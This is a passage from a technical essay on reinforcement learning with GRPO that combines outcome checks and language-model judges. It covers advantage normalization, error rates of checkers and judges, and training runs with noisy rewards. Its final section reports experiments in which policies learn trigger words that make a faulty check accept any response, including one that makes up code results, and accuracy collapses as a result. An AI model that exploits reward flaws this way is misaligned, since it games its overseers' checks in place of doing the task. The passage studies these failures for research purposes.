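When every rollout in a group fails, r is 0 for all of them and σr is zero. The centred reward is λ(s − s̄), the standard deviation is λσs, and dividing one by the other gives

A_R = λ(s − s̄) / (λσs) = A_s

When every rollout in a group fails, or every one passes, the mixing weight λ cancels out of the advantages. If all eight rollouts in the running example had failed but kept their judge scores, the two responses that scored 0.9 would get advantages of about +1.7 whether λ was 1 or 0.01.

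This creates a jump at λ = 0. Without a judge, a uniform group contributes no reward gradient. With any positive λ, it contributes a full-size update whose direction depends only on the judge. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the change is very steep rather than a true jump.) Setting λ = 0.01 therefore limits the judge's influence only in mixed groups. On the harder problem set in Agrawal and colleagues' measurements, about four fifths of the prompts had only failed rollouts before training, so the judge would set the direction for most of the prompts.

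When every response in a group fails, at least one still gets a positive advantage unless the judge gives them all the same score. If the high-scoring failures are closer to a solution, this is the partial credit the judge was supposed to provide, but if they aren't, the outcome reward does nothing to correct the update.

A judge that gives every response in a group the same score doesn't affect the update, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant. But even slight differences in judge scores can have a large effect. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, and the judge gives seven of them 1.0 and one 0.99. The seven have advantages of +0.38 and the eighth has −2.65, the same as if its score had been 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the information that the scores barely differed.

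Han and colleagues got a judge like this when they replaced their reward model with a general 7-billion-parameter model given written grading instructions. It gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5%). They used the score as a multiplier, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen in a sum. But if a judge gives top scores at that rate, independently for each rollout, about 69% of groups of eight will have unanimous scores. In the other 31%, one or two lower scores will determine the whole update if the group is otherwise uniform.

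Leaving out the division avoids this. The advantage is then λ(s − s̄), which is +0.5 for the two high-scoring responses at λ = 1 and +0.005 at λ = 0.01.

### When the two rewards pull in opposite directions

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) also derives the summed advantage and uses it to argue against adding rewards. It trains models to predict past events, such as which of five stocks did best, using only information from before a cutoff date. One reward measures the prediction's accuracy. The other falls as more claims in the reasoning rely on later information. A language model helps count these claims by checking whether the stated dates are plausible.

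Their first objection is scale dominance, meaning that the relative weight of two rewards in the update depends on how much each varies within the group. If accuracy varies a lot and the number of forbidden claims hardly varies, the forbidden-claims reward has almost no influence, whatever weight the designer intended. This is a defect for their purposes, since a single forbidden claim invalidates the prediction. With an unreliable judge, it can be a safeguard, because a judge that barely distinguishes between the rollouts has little influence in mixed groups.

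They also prove that the gradients of the two rewards can conflict. A group might contain only two kinds of response, those that obey the cutoff but predict badly and those that break it but predict well. The reward for prediction gives the second kind a positive advantage and the first a negative one, and the reward for obeying the cutoff does the reverse. Because there are only two kinds, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, and so are the gradients.

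When ρ = −1, the standard deviation of the sum is |σr − λσs|. The summed advantages equal the outcome advantages if λσs is smaller than σr, and the judge's advantages if it is larger. The switch is abrupt because GRPO rescales the summed rewards to unit standard deviation, however small the difference between σr and λσs. If λσs equals σr, the rewards cancel and the group contributes nothing.

Zhang and Stadie don't measure how often real groups come close to this. They first trained with a weighted sum, which failed badly. Within 50 steps, the share of listed evidence that the model cited in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%. By step 200, over 90% of responses were too malformed to parse. However, the reward at that stage didn't include evidence citation, and Zhang and Stadie attribute the malformed responses to a penalty that was too weak. The failure is therefore better evidence that training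 doesn't maintain unrewarded behavior than that summing rewards produces conflicting gradients. They later replaced the sum with a gate that applies one reward at a time to each group.

### Normalizing each reward separately

If the judge's influence varies with σs/σr, an obvious remedy is to remove both standard deviations before adding. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) does this. As Hu and colleagues describe it, GDPO computes the advantages for each reward within the group, adds them with their weights, and then rescales the result over the whole batch:

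A_GDPO ∝ A_r + λA_s

λ now means the same thing in every mixed group. At λ = 1, the judge and the outcome check have equal weight wherever both distinguish between rollouts. In the running example, this gives the judge more weight than in the plain sum, because its scores were less spread out than the outcome rewards. Rollout 3 has an outcome advantage of −0.58 and a judge advantage of +1.71, so the update reinforces it once λ exceeds 0.58/1.71, or about 0.34, compared with 0.5 in the plain sum. A developer who switches to GDPO and keeps the old λ may reinforce judge errors that the outcome reward previously outweighed.

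GDPO handles uniform groups better because λ still reduces the judge's advantages there. The outcome advantages in these groups are zero and the judge's are multiplied by λ, so at λ = 0.1 the high-scoring responses in the all-failed group get +0.17 instead of +1.7. The batch-level step multiplies all advantages by one common factor, so it doesn't change the ratio of advantages in uniform groups to those in mixed groups. The weight λ would cancel again only if every group in the batch were uniform.

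The drawback is that GDPO magnifies small differences between judge scores in mixed groups too. In the plain sum, a difference of 0.01 between judge scores has almost no effect in a group with both passes and failures. GDPO scales differences of 0.01 and 0.5 to the same size, so it amplifies noise if the small differences are mostly noise.

Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, leaves the sum as it is and changes only the divisor. Instead of the standard deviation of the total, it uses the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations between the rewards, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1. For two rewards that gives

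A_Corr = (centred R) / √(2 + 2ρ)

CorrGRPO uses the same divisor for every rollout in a group, so within the group the update keeps the direction it had in GRPO and changes only in length. The threshold for rollout 3 stays at 0.5, but the amount each group counts in the batch changes.

If a reward is constant within the group, CorrGRPO leaves it out of the divisor, which is then 1 when only the judge's scores vary. So λ doesn't cancel in uniform groups here either. In the running example, the methods compare as follows:

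| Method | λ above which rollout 3 gains | Advantage of a high-scoring failure in the all-failed group, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, ordinary GRPO | 0.50 | +1.71 |
| Sum, no division by the standard deviation | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| GDPO | 0.34 | +0.17 (before the batch-level step) |
| CorrGRPO | 0.50 | +0.05 |

CorrGRPO's divisor shrinks to almost zero when a judge and an outcome check contradict each other completely (ρ = −1). Only a small constant, which keeps the divisor from falling below 0.001 in Hu and colleagues' code, prevents division by zero. Suppose a pass/fail judge accepts all the failures in a group and rejects all the passes, with λ = 0.5 and a pass rate of 25%. The centred rewards are +0.375 for the passes and −0.125 for the failures, so the passes would get advantages of about 375, compared with 1.73 under ordinary GRPO. This one group could outweigh the rest of the batch unless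 some other safeguard limits the size of the update. The problem doesn't arise with equal weights, because two perfectly opposed pass/fail rewards then cancel and the centred rewards are zero too.

### How the methods perform

Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on code generation, with models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The reward had seven parts, including whether the program ran, whether it passed every test, how closely its structure resembled a reference solution and how fast it was. These are the average shares of problems solved at the first attempt, over four benchmarks:

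| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO stayed within 0.2 points of GRPO except with the largest model, where it led by 1.6 points. CorrGRPO scored highest overall at every model size, but not on every benchmark. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 10.29% of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, while GRPO solved 13.14%. Putting CorrGRPO's divisor into GDPO's batch-level step lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 48.88% to 48.21%.

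CorrGRPO also beat GRPO on average in tool calling, by 1.8 to 2.7 points. In a third set of experiments, agents had to finish a task while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On a benchmark not used in training, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for one model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for another.

It is hard to say why changing the divisor helps this much. CorrGRPO changes the weight of each group relative to the others. It also changes the average size of the advantages, and therefore the balance between the reward and any KL penalty. In the running example at λ = 1, its advantages are 37% as large as GRPO's. The comparisons with GRPO and GDPO do not separate these effects. Hu and colleagues also report that policies trained with CorrGRPO often kept more variety in their responses for longer, which may be part of the explanation.

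A more basic limitation is that every reward in these experiments came from a program, so the results don't cover the errors a language-model judge would make. Hu and colleagues state that their normalization doesn't correct biased rewards. It can't, because it doesn't change the direction of each group's update.

### Similar advantages, different gradients

So far, "direction" has meant the pattern of advantages within a group. But the weights move along the gradient, and similar patterns of advantages can produce quite different gradients.

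Write ∇ᵢ for ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), the direction in weight space that makes rollout i more likely. Ignoring clipping, the gradient from one group is the average of Aᵢ · ∇ᵢ. Let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of ∇ᵢ and ∇ⱼ, which is large when two rollouts have long gradients that point the same way. For two sets of advantages A and B, the cosine between the resulting gradients is

cos = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢ Kᵢⱼ Bⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Aᵢ Kᵢⱼ Aⱼ · Σᵢⱼ Bᵢ Kᵢⱼ Bⱼ )

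If all the ∇ᵢ have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, this reduces to the correlation between A and B. The same holds if they also share one common component, which cancels because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Real rollouts satisfy neither condition exactly, because some responses are much longer or less probable than others, and some are near copies of each other.

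At λ = 1, the summed and outcome advantages have a correlation of 0.90. If the rollouts' gradients are perpendicular but rollout 3's is three times as long as the others, the cosine between the two resulting updates drops to 0.53. At five times as long, the cosine is 0.11, and beyond about 5.6 times it is negative. The cosine falls because the two sets of advantages disagree in sign only on rollout 3, and a longer gradient gives that disagreement more weight.

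Similarity between rollouts can also make a judge's error harmless. The judge-only advantages have a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome advantages, mainly because the judge overrates rollout 3 and underrates rollout 2. But if all the gradients have equal length and those of rollouts 2 and 3 have a cosine of 0.9, perhaps because the two responses share all their steps except the last, the cosine between the judge-only gradient and the outcome gradient is 0.92. Making the wrong response more likely also makes the right one more likely, because they are almost the same text.

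This changes the condition for the summed update to oppose the outcome reward. Let g_r and g_s be the gradients that the two sets of advantages would produce separately. The summed gradient has a negative inner product with g_r when

cos(g_r, g_s) < −(σr · |g_r|) / (λσs · |g_s|)

where the bars stand for length. This is the earlier condition on ρ, with the cosine in place of the correlation and the lengths of the gradients added. It can hold even when ρ is positive. Checking it takes the gradients of individual rollouts, which are expensive to compute, but no extra labels.

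The same inner products determine how gradients combine across prompts. The batch gradient sums the groups' contributions, and those that share a direction grow faster than those that don't. A hundred gradients of equal length add up to a hundred times the length of one if they all point the same way, but only ten times if they are mutually perpendicular. If a judge overrates a confident tone, its error may push the weights in much the same direction on every prompt. What makes an answer correct varies more from problem to problem, although some of it, such as checking one's work, is surely shared. A judge error that looks minor in each group's advantages can therefore make up a much larger part of the update.

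## What does it mean when the outcome check and the judge agree or disagree?

When the two rewards disagree about a rollout, the mixing weight and the spread of the scores determine which one dominates a weighted sum, regardless of which is right. To decide which one should dominate, we need to know what causes disagreements and how common each cause is.

Count any judge score above 0.5 as acceptance. Each rollout then falls into one of four cells, and the running example has at least one rollout in each:

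| Outcome check | Judge | Running example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Rollout 1 | The response is good; or the answer is right, the reasoning is bad and the judge missed it; or both rely on the same wrong answer key |
| Accepts | Rejects | Rollout 2 | The answer is right but the reasoning is bad; or the judge misread an unusual solution; or the tests missed a bug that the judge caught |
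| Rejects | Accepts | Rollout 3 | The answer is right but in the wrong notation; or the answer key is wrong; or the response is wrong but convincing |
| Rejects | Rejects | Rollouts 4–8 | The response is wrong; or it is right and both missed it |

Knowing only whether the outcome check and the judge agree reveals little, because the answer key may be wrong. When it is, a correct response fails the outcome check. A judge that doesn't see the key may accept that response and look lenient, while a judge that sees the key will probably reject it, which looks like solid agreement. Wrong keys are not rare. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

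Even when the outcome check and the judge both correctly reject a response, the judge's reason may be wrong. *When Verification Fails* (2026) separates rejections that identify the actual error from "lucky catches", which reject a wrong solution for an invalid or unrelated reason. With the baseline prompt, the model acting as judge rejected 75 wrong solutions to graduate-level science questions and gave a valid reason for 19. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it gave a valid reason for 30 of 117 rejections. A wrong reason doesn't change a pass/fail verdict, but it matters when every rollout fails and the judge has to rank the failures, because a judge that can't find the error has little basis for deciding which response came closest to being correct.

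### When neither is wrong

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the task is to find the fewest weighings that will identify it. The response starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides should weigh 3 and 8 grams, so seeing which is heavier reveals nothing about the counterfeit. The response draws conclusions from it anyway and ends with the correct answer, 2.

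The outcome check accepts this response, and a good process reward model should reject it. The two measure different things, so which verdict counts as an error depends on the choice of r*.

Ye and colleagues had Claude, a language model, assess the reasoning in 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter model. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. They then ranked the correct responses by their process reward model's scores, and the lower half contained 65.88% of the flawed ones. So about 35% of the responses in the lower half were flawed, compared with 18% in the upper half. A low score on a correct answer is therefore a warning sign, but Claude considered the reasoning sound in about two thirds of the low-scoring responses. Since Claude is also a learned judge, these figures measure agreement between two judges.

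They also argue that lucky answers bias the gradient. Let α be the share of responses with valid reasoning, and suppose that valid reasoning always leads to the right answer while invalid reasoning does so with probability ε. The expected outcome reward is then

α + ε(1 − α) = ε + (1 − ε)α

If ε is the same for all kinds of bad reasoning, this has the same form as a check with random false positives, so the signal for valid reasoning is multiplied by 1 − ε but keeps its direction. The bias comes from differences in ε between kinds of bad reasoning. Such differences surely exist, because guessing a small whole number succeeds more often than guessing a fraction. Training will favor the kind of bad reasoning that succeeds most often.

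In the opposite case, a response has sound steps but a slip at the end. If the judge averages its step scores, nine good steps and one bad one still give a high score. That score is wrong if r* means a correct answer, but the developer may have added the judge to give this kind of partial credit.

Human labels, like outcome checks, can be wrong when a judge disagrees with them. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) includes a manual review of proofs that annotators had marked correct and a model had rejected. When the model was GPT-5-mini or stronger, most of these rejections pointed to critical errors that the annotators had missed, though many smaller models did reject good proofs. Label errors can therefore inflate a strong judge's measured false-negative rate.

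### How often outcome checks are wrong

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, so at least 99% of accepted answers are correct. Average recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, is 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions.

*TinyV* (2025) audited 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of rejections, not of correct answers, so it is not a false-negative rate. If a checker rejects 10.4% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, 38.5% of its rejections will be mistaken when about 86% of all responses are correct. As the policy improves, the share of rejections that are mistaken grows, even if the checker stays the same.

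The rate also depends on the checker's settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests checkers on rewritten versions of the reference answer that are guaranteed to be equivalent to it. When the rewriting changed only white space, two configurations of the same mathematics library rejected 50.0% and 37.2% of the versions, while a plain string comparison rejected 4.4%. With square roots, the string comparison rejected 35.1% and one of the library configurations rejected 0.2%. Another checker made no mistakes on the answers it could parse but returned no verdict on 12.7% of inputs, which also become false negatives if the training code counts a missing verdict as a failure. The rewritten answers were not sampled from a policy, so these rates are better evidence of where checkers fail than of how often they fail in training.

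Test suites for code tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong code. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests of MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, accept 15.3% of samples that a larger test suite rejects. But on inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so the larger suite also made mistakes.

Language models often write checks that reject correct solutions. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines checks that models write for agent tasks and finds that 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections come from checks that reject every test case, good or bad. In training, a check like that would make every group for its task an all-fail group, so the judge would determine the whole reward gradient for that task.

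Rule-based checkers also show some of this clustering. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for checker failures across eight rollouts for the same prompt, where 0 means that failures within a group are unrelated and 1 means that they all occur together. Part of this correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompt, which all eight rollouts share. Still, if the judge accepts most of a group and the check rejects all of it, it makes sense to inspect the check and its answer key before blaming the judge.

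### How often judges are wrong

Generative judges, language models that write or select a verdict, mostly err by accepting wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the MATH-500 figures used earlier to calculate J. Out of 500 responses, the judge wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81, while the rule-based checker wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected 52. One response the judge accepted contained a miscopied version of the problem followed by a long string of empty answer boxes.

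The resulting percentages, 33.6%, 16.2% and 10.4%, are shares of all 500 responses. The Youden index needs the false positives as a share of wrong responses and the false negatives as a share of correct ones. If a fraction p of the responses was correct, the judge's index is

J = 1 − 0.336/(1 − p) − 0.162/p

This is at most 0.035, whatever the value of p. The earlier J of 0.50 came from treating the percentages as class-conditional rates, so it greatly overstates how well this judge did. On these 500 responses, the judge's verdicts carried almost no information about correctness. The rule-based checker's J also drops, from 0.90 to 0.79 if half of the responses were correct.

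Other measurements are more favorable to judges but show that they also err toward leniency. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge of science answers that wrongly accepted 19.8% of rubric items and wrongly rejected 4.4%. They also note that, in one comparison of several verifiers, the samples the verifiers disagreed on were mostly incorrect, which suggests that some judges were too lenient.

There are exceptions. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejects many correct responses and accepts few wrong ones. Specialized verifiers are usually more accurate than general models but miss valid variants of an answer. A judge's error rates also vary with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the model that generated the response. One judge without access to a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The same judge rejected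 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing.

### When the check rejects and the judge accepts

This cell contains both correct answers that the checker wrongly rejects and the judge accepts, and wrong answers that the judge would reward by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the proportions. Suppose a rule-based checker rejects 10.4% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, while a judge accepts 33.6% of wrong responses and rejects 16.2% of correct ones. These percentages come from Cai and colleagues, and we treat them as class-conditional rates. We also assume that the checker and judge err independently, given whether the response is correct.

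A correct response lands in this cell with probability 0.104 × 0.838 = 0.087, and a wrong one with probability 1 × 0.336. If a fraction p of the rollouts is correct, then

P(correct | check rejects, judge accepts) = 0.087p / (0.087p + 0.336(1 − p))

| Share of rollouts that are correct | Chance that a rejected rollout is correct | … if the judge accepts it | … if the judge rejects it too |
|---|---|---|---|
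| 5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 29% | 51% | 9.2% |

The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that the response is correct by 0.838/0.336, or about 2.5, whatever the pass rate, but on hard prompts those odds start very low. With these error rates, a response in this cell is more likely right than wrong only if more than 79% of all rollouts are correct. On prompts where nearly every response fails, which is where the developer most wants the judge's help, almost every apparent rescue is a false positive.

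Acceptance by a stricter judge is much stronger evidence that a response is correct. With AceMath-7B-RM's rates (2.0% false positives and 39.2% false negatives), acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by about 30. The chance that the response is correct becomes 14% at a pass rate of 5%, 58% at 30% and 93% at 80%. The two judges have similar Youden indices, but the stricter one is far more useful for overruling a strict check. I expect the stricter judge to do less well in practice, because its false-positive rate was measured on artificially corrupted answers.

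Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge that compares the response with the answer key may fail on the same notation as the rule-based checker. If the lenient judge accepted only half of the correct answers that the checker rejects, the 51% figure would fall to 38%. If it accepted all of them, the figure would rise only to 55%, because the judge's false positives would still make up much of the cell.

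A judge can overturn correct rejections as well as mistaken ones, so the share it overturns is not the share that were mistakes. During training runs by Cai and colleagues, a small language model overturned 23% to 27% of the rule-based rejections it reviewed. Even if the rule had made no mistakes, a judge with a false positive rate of 33.6% would have overturned about a third of the rejections.

### Shared errors

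The usual argument for trusting agreement is that two independent assessors are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The average was 0.39. The effective number of independent votes among k judges with average error correlation φ is

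n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, that gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise n above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Item difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy.

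Classifying sentence pairs is very different from checking mathematics, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found almost the same number, 2.0 effective votes, on a test of choosing the better of two responses, which is much closer to a reward model's task.

These results concern agreement among language models. A rule-based checker fails for different reasons, such as a missing bracket, so its errors may be less correlated with a judge's. The correlation rises when the checker and the judge share an input, such as a wrong answer key, or when the outcome check relies on a language model, for example, to compare a long answer with the reference.

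### Agreement across prompts and within them

Agreement can also be high when the judge can't tell good rollouts from bad ones on the same prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 10%. A judge that accepts every rollout on the easy prompts and rejects every rollout on the hard ones agrees with the outcome check on 90% of rollouts, and the correlation between them is 0.8. But this judge gives every rollout in a group the same score, so it contributes nothing to the update.

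*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a milder version of this problem. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest came from agreement between the judge and the reference about which prompts got better responses on average.

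GRPO uses only the score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a judge like this one would produce advantages with a cosine of roughly 0.27 to the reference advantages, not 0.47. Landesberg studied picking the best of several responses and didn't measure training. The four responses also came from different models or instructions. Rollouts from a single policy probably differ less in quality, which would make them harder to rank.

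When Landesberg used the judge to pick the best of the four, its picks achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. One reason was that the judge used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the comparisons between similar candidates were ties. A tie is less harmful in GRPO than a wrong ranking because tied rollouts get equal advantages, but the judge then doesn't help distinguish between them.

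In many of these ties, the judge had a preference that its scores didn't show. When it compared the two responses directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on the same pairs. Among the previously tied pairs whose reference scores differed, the judge was right 78.5% of the time, with the few remaining ties counted separately. The way a developer asks for a judgment can therefore matter as much as the choice of judge model.

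### Agreement that only repeats the outcome

Even a judge that agrees perfectly with the outcome check within a group may add no useful signal. If the judge gives 0.9 to every pass and 0.2 to every failure, its advantages are identical to the outcome advantages, so adding its score to the reward changes nothing under ordinary GRPO. In groups where every rollout passes or every rollout fails, the judge gives them all the same score. A judge that sees the answer key and only checks whether the final answer matches is likely to behave this way, except when it occasionally interprets notation better than the rule-based check does. A reward model that learned to predict the outcome is also likely to behave this way.

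The judge adds information to the outcome reward only if it scores rollouts with the same outcome differently. The variation in its scores within a group has two parts: the difference between the average pass and the average failure, and the differences among the passes and among the failures. In the running example, the average judge score is 0.6 for the passes and 0.33 for the failures. That gap explains only 16% of the variance in the judge's scores. The other 84% comes from differences between rollouts with the same outcome, which the outcome reward doesn't capture.

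Whether that 84% helps depends on what it measures. The judge may have given rollout 2 a score of 0.3 because its reasoning was bad, which the outcome check can't detect, or because its solution was unfamiliar. The judge's agreement rate with the outcome check is the same either way, so a developer can't use it to tell a useful judge from a harmful one.

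## Which judge errors harm training, and how much?

Unlike agreement rates, training runs with known errors can distinguish a useful judge from a harmful one. Most of these runs use a single faulty reward, either an outcome check that researchers corrupted on purpose or a judge on its own. They show what an error does when there is no second reward to offset it, so any conclusion about a sum of two rewards is an inference.

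### Random errors: slower learning or a different outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how random errors change a whole GRPO run. For one prompt, they sort responses into right and wrong, ignore sampling noise, and follow the pass rate p over time. In the simplest case, with a small learning rate η, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

J is the Youden index of the check, and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards on that prompt. Learning is slowest on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves, because p(1 − p) is small there. As with a single update, the direction depends on the sign of J. The pass rate rises towards 1 when J is positive, has no systematic trend when J is zero, and falls towards 0 when J is negative.

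As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. A prompt that the policy never solves is an exception, because a pass rate of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever J is.

A KL penalty changes this conclusion because it pulls the pass rate towards the reference model's, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. With a positive J, the pass rate settles above the reference but below 1. Under a strong penalty, the gain over the reference is proportional to J/σ, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training, and longer training doesn't recover the difference. With a negative J, the penalty prevents complete collapse, but if it is weak, the pass rate may still fall almost to zero.

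Rad and colleagues ran their experiments without a KL penalty, so the equilibrium remains theoretical. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped test verdicts at random, with five runs per setting. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems after 1,410 steps. The last column applies their formula to a prompt with Qwen2.5-3B's starting accuracy of 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy | Gain as a share of the clean run's | Predicted initial speed as a share of the clean run's |
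|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −1.58 | −0.07 |

The sign of J correctly predicts the direction. None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one, but the claim about fate concerns unlimited training. Rad and colleagues do not determine where the curves would end.

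The two runs with J = 0.3 performed differently because one had only false negatives and the other only false positives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but by their own late-stage rates the run with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse. The early-stage formula explains the gap better, because false positives increase σ when most responses are wrong.

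The formula fails badly in the last row. It predicts a slow decline, at 7% of the clean run's speed, but the policy lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew longer and hit the length limit, where the training code scored them as failures. That would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

### Errors on single responses and on whole groups

The same error rate can do different amounts of damage depending on whether the errors within a group occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on MBPP, where each problem has three unit tests and the reward is the share of tests passed. They flipped test results with a probability of 10% in four ways. These are the final rewards, measured with the true tests on 90 validation problems:

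| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

All four kinds of noise have the same effect on the expected reward, but GRPO doesn't use the expected reward. Flipping a whole group turns every reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantages are 1 − 2p times the clean ones. At p = 10%, they shrink to 80% of their clean size, but their signs and relative sizes stay the same.

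Flipping the verdicts on individual rollouts can change the ranking within a group and create differences where there were none. If all eight rollouts in a group pass and every verdict flips, they all fail, and the group still contributes no update. If each verdict flips independently with probability 10%, there is a 57% chance that the eight verdicts will no longer all match, and the errors then determine the group's whole update. A policy that already passes most tests has many groups in which every rollout passes.

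The single-rollout rows better match how a judge errs, since a judge usually scores responses one at a time. They are also the least certain, because they rest on only two runs for Qwen and one for GLM. For whole-group noise, Plesner and colleagues ran Qwen three to six times per setting. At noise rates up to 20%, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the clean run, but the confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

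The experiments also drew fresh noise each time a problem came up. A wrong answer key affects a whole group too, but it is wrong in the same way every time, so these results don't show that training tolerates wrong answer keys.

In two further runs, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge that predicted from the code which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final reward was 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results. A smaller share of the 4-billion-parameter judge's acceptances were right, but that share also falls when the policy gets worse, so one run per judge can't show which property of the judge lowered the reward.

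### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the true answer, and added one error at a time to an otherwise perfect check. With the perfect check, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. The faulty checks had three different effects:

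- **Delay:** the policy learned more slowly but ended up at a similar level. Moderate random errors did this, and so did rejecting correct answers in a common format.
- **Plateau:** the policy improved, then stopped too early. This happened when the check accepted answers that were merely close. By about step 50 it accepted nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rewards were equal and little signal remained.
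- **Collapse:** the policy lost the ability it had. This happened with one of two trigger words that made the check accept any response.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviors. One was part of a polite opening, after which the policy still did the arithmetic. The other appeared in program code that the policy could write but not run, so it made up the result.

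Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. It is the average advantage, calculated with true rewards, of the responses that contain the trigger:

C = average of A* over the responses with the trigger

In the running example, suppose a judge accepts any response in a confident tone, and only rollouts 1 and 3 have that tone. Their true advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, so C is +0.58. Confident responses are better than average here, and rewarding the tone would probably cause a plateau. If only rollout 3, which is wrong, had that tone, C would be −0.58, and the policy could collapse.

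They then trained OLMo with many three-token triggers. Common triggers led to collapse when C was negative and usually to a plateau when C was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C mostly died out, because the policy seldom produced them and the true reward discouraged them. But rare triggers with a positive C could still spread along with correct answers and cause a plateau.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss in accuracy tracks the product of the trigger's conditional advantage, C, and its initial frequency. They report accuracy of 85.6% with the clean check, 64.3% with the polite opening and 0.6% with the code trigger. The product is a good warning of collapse, but it is near zero for any rare trigger, and in the training runs, such triggers could still cause a plateau. Calculating C also requires true rewards, which a developer with an unreliable check may not have.

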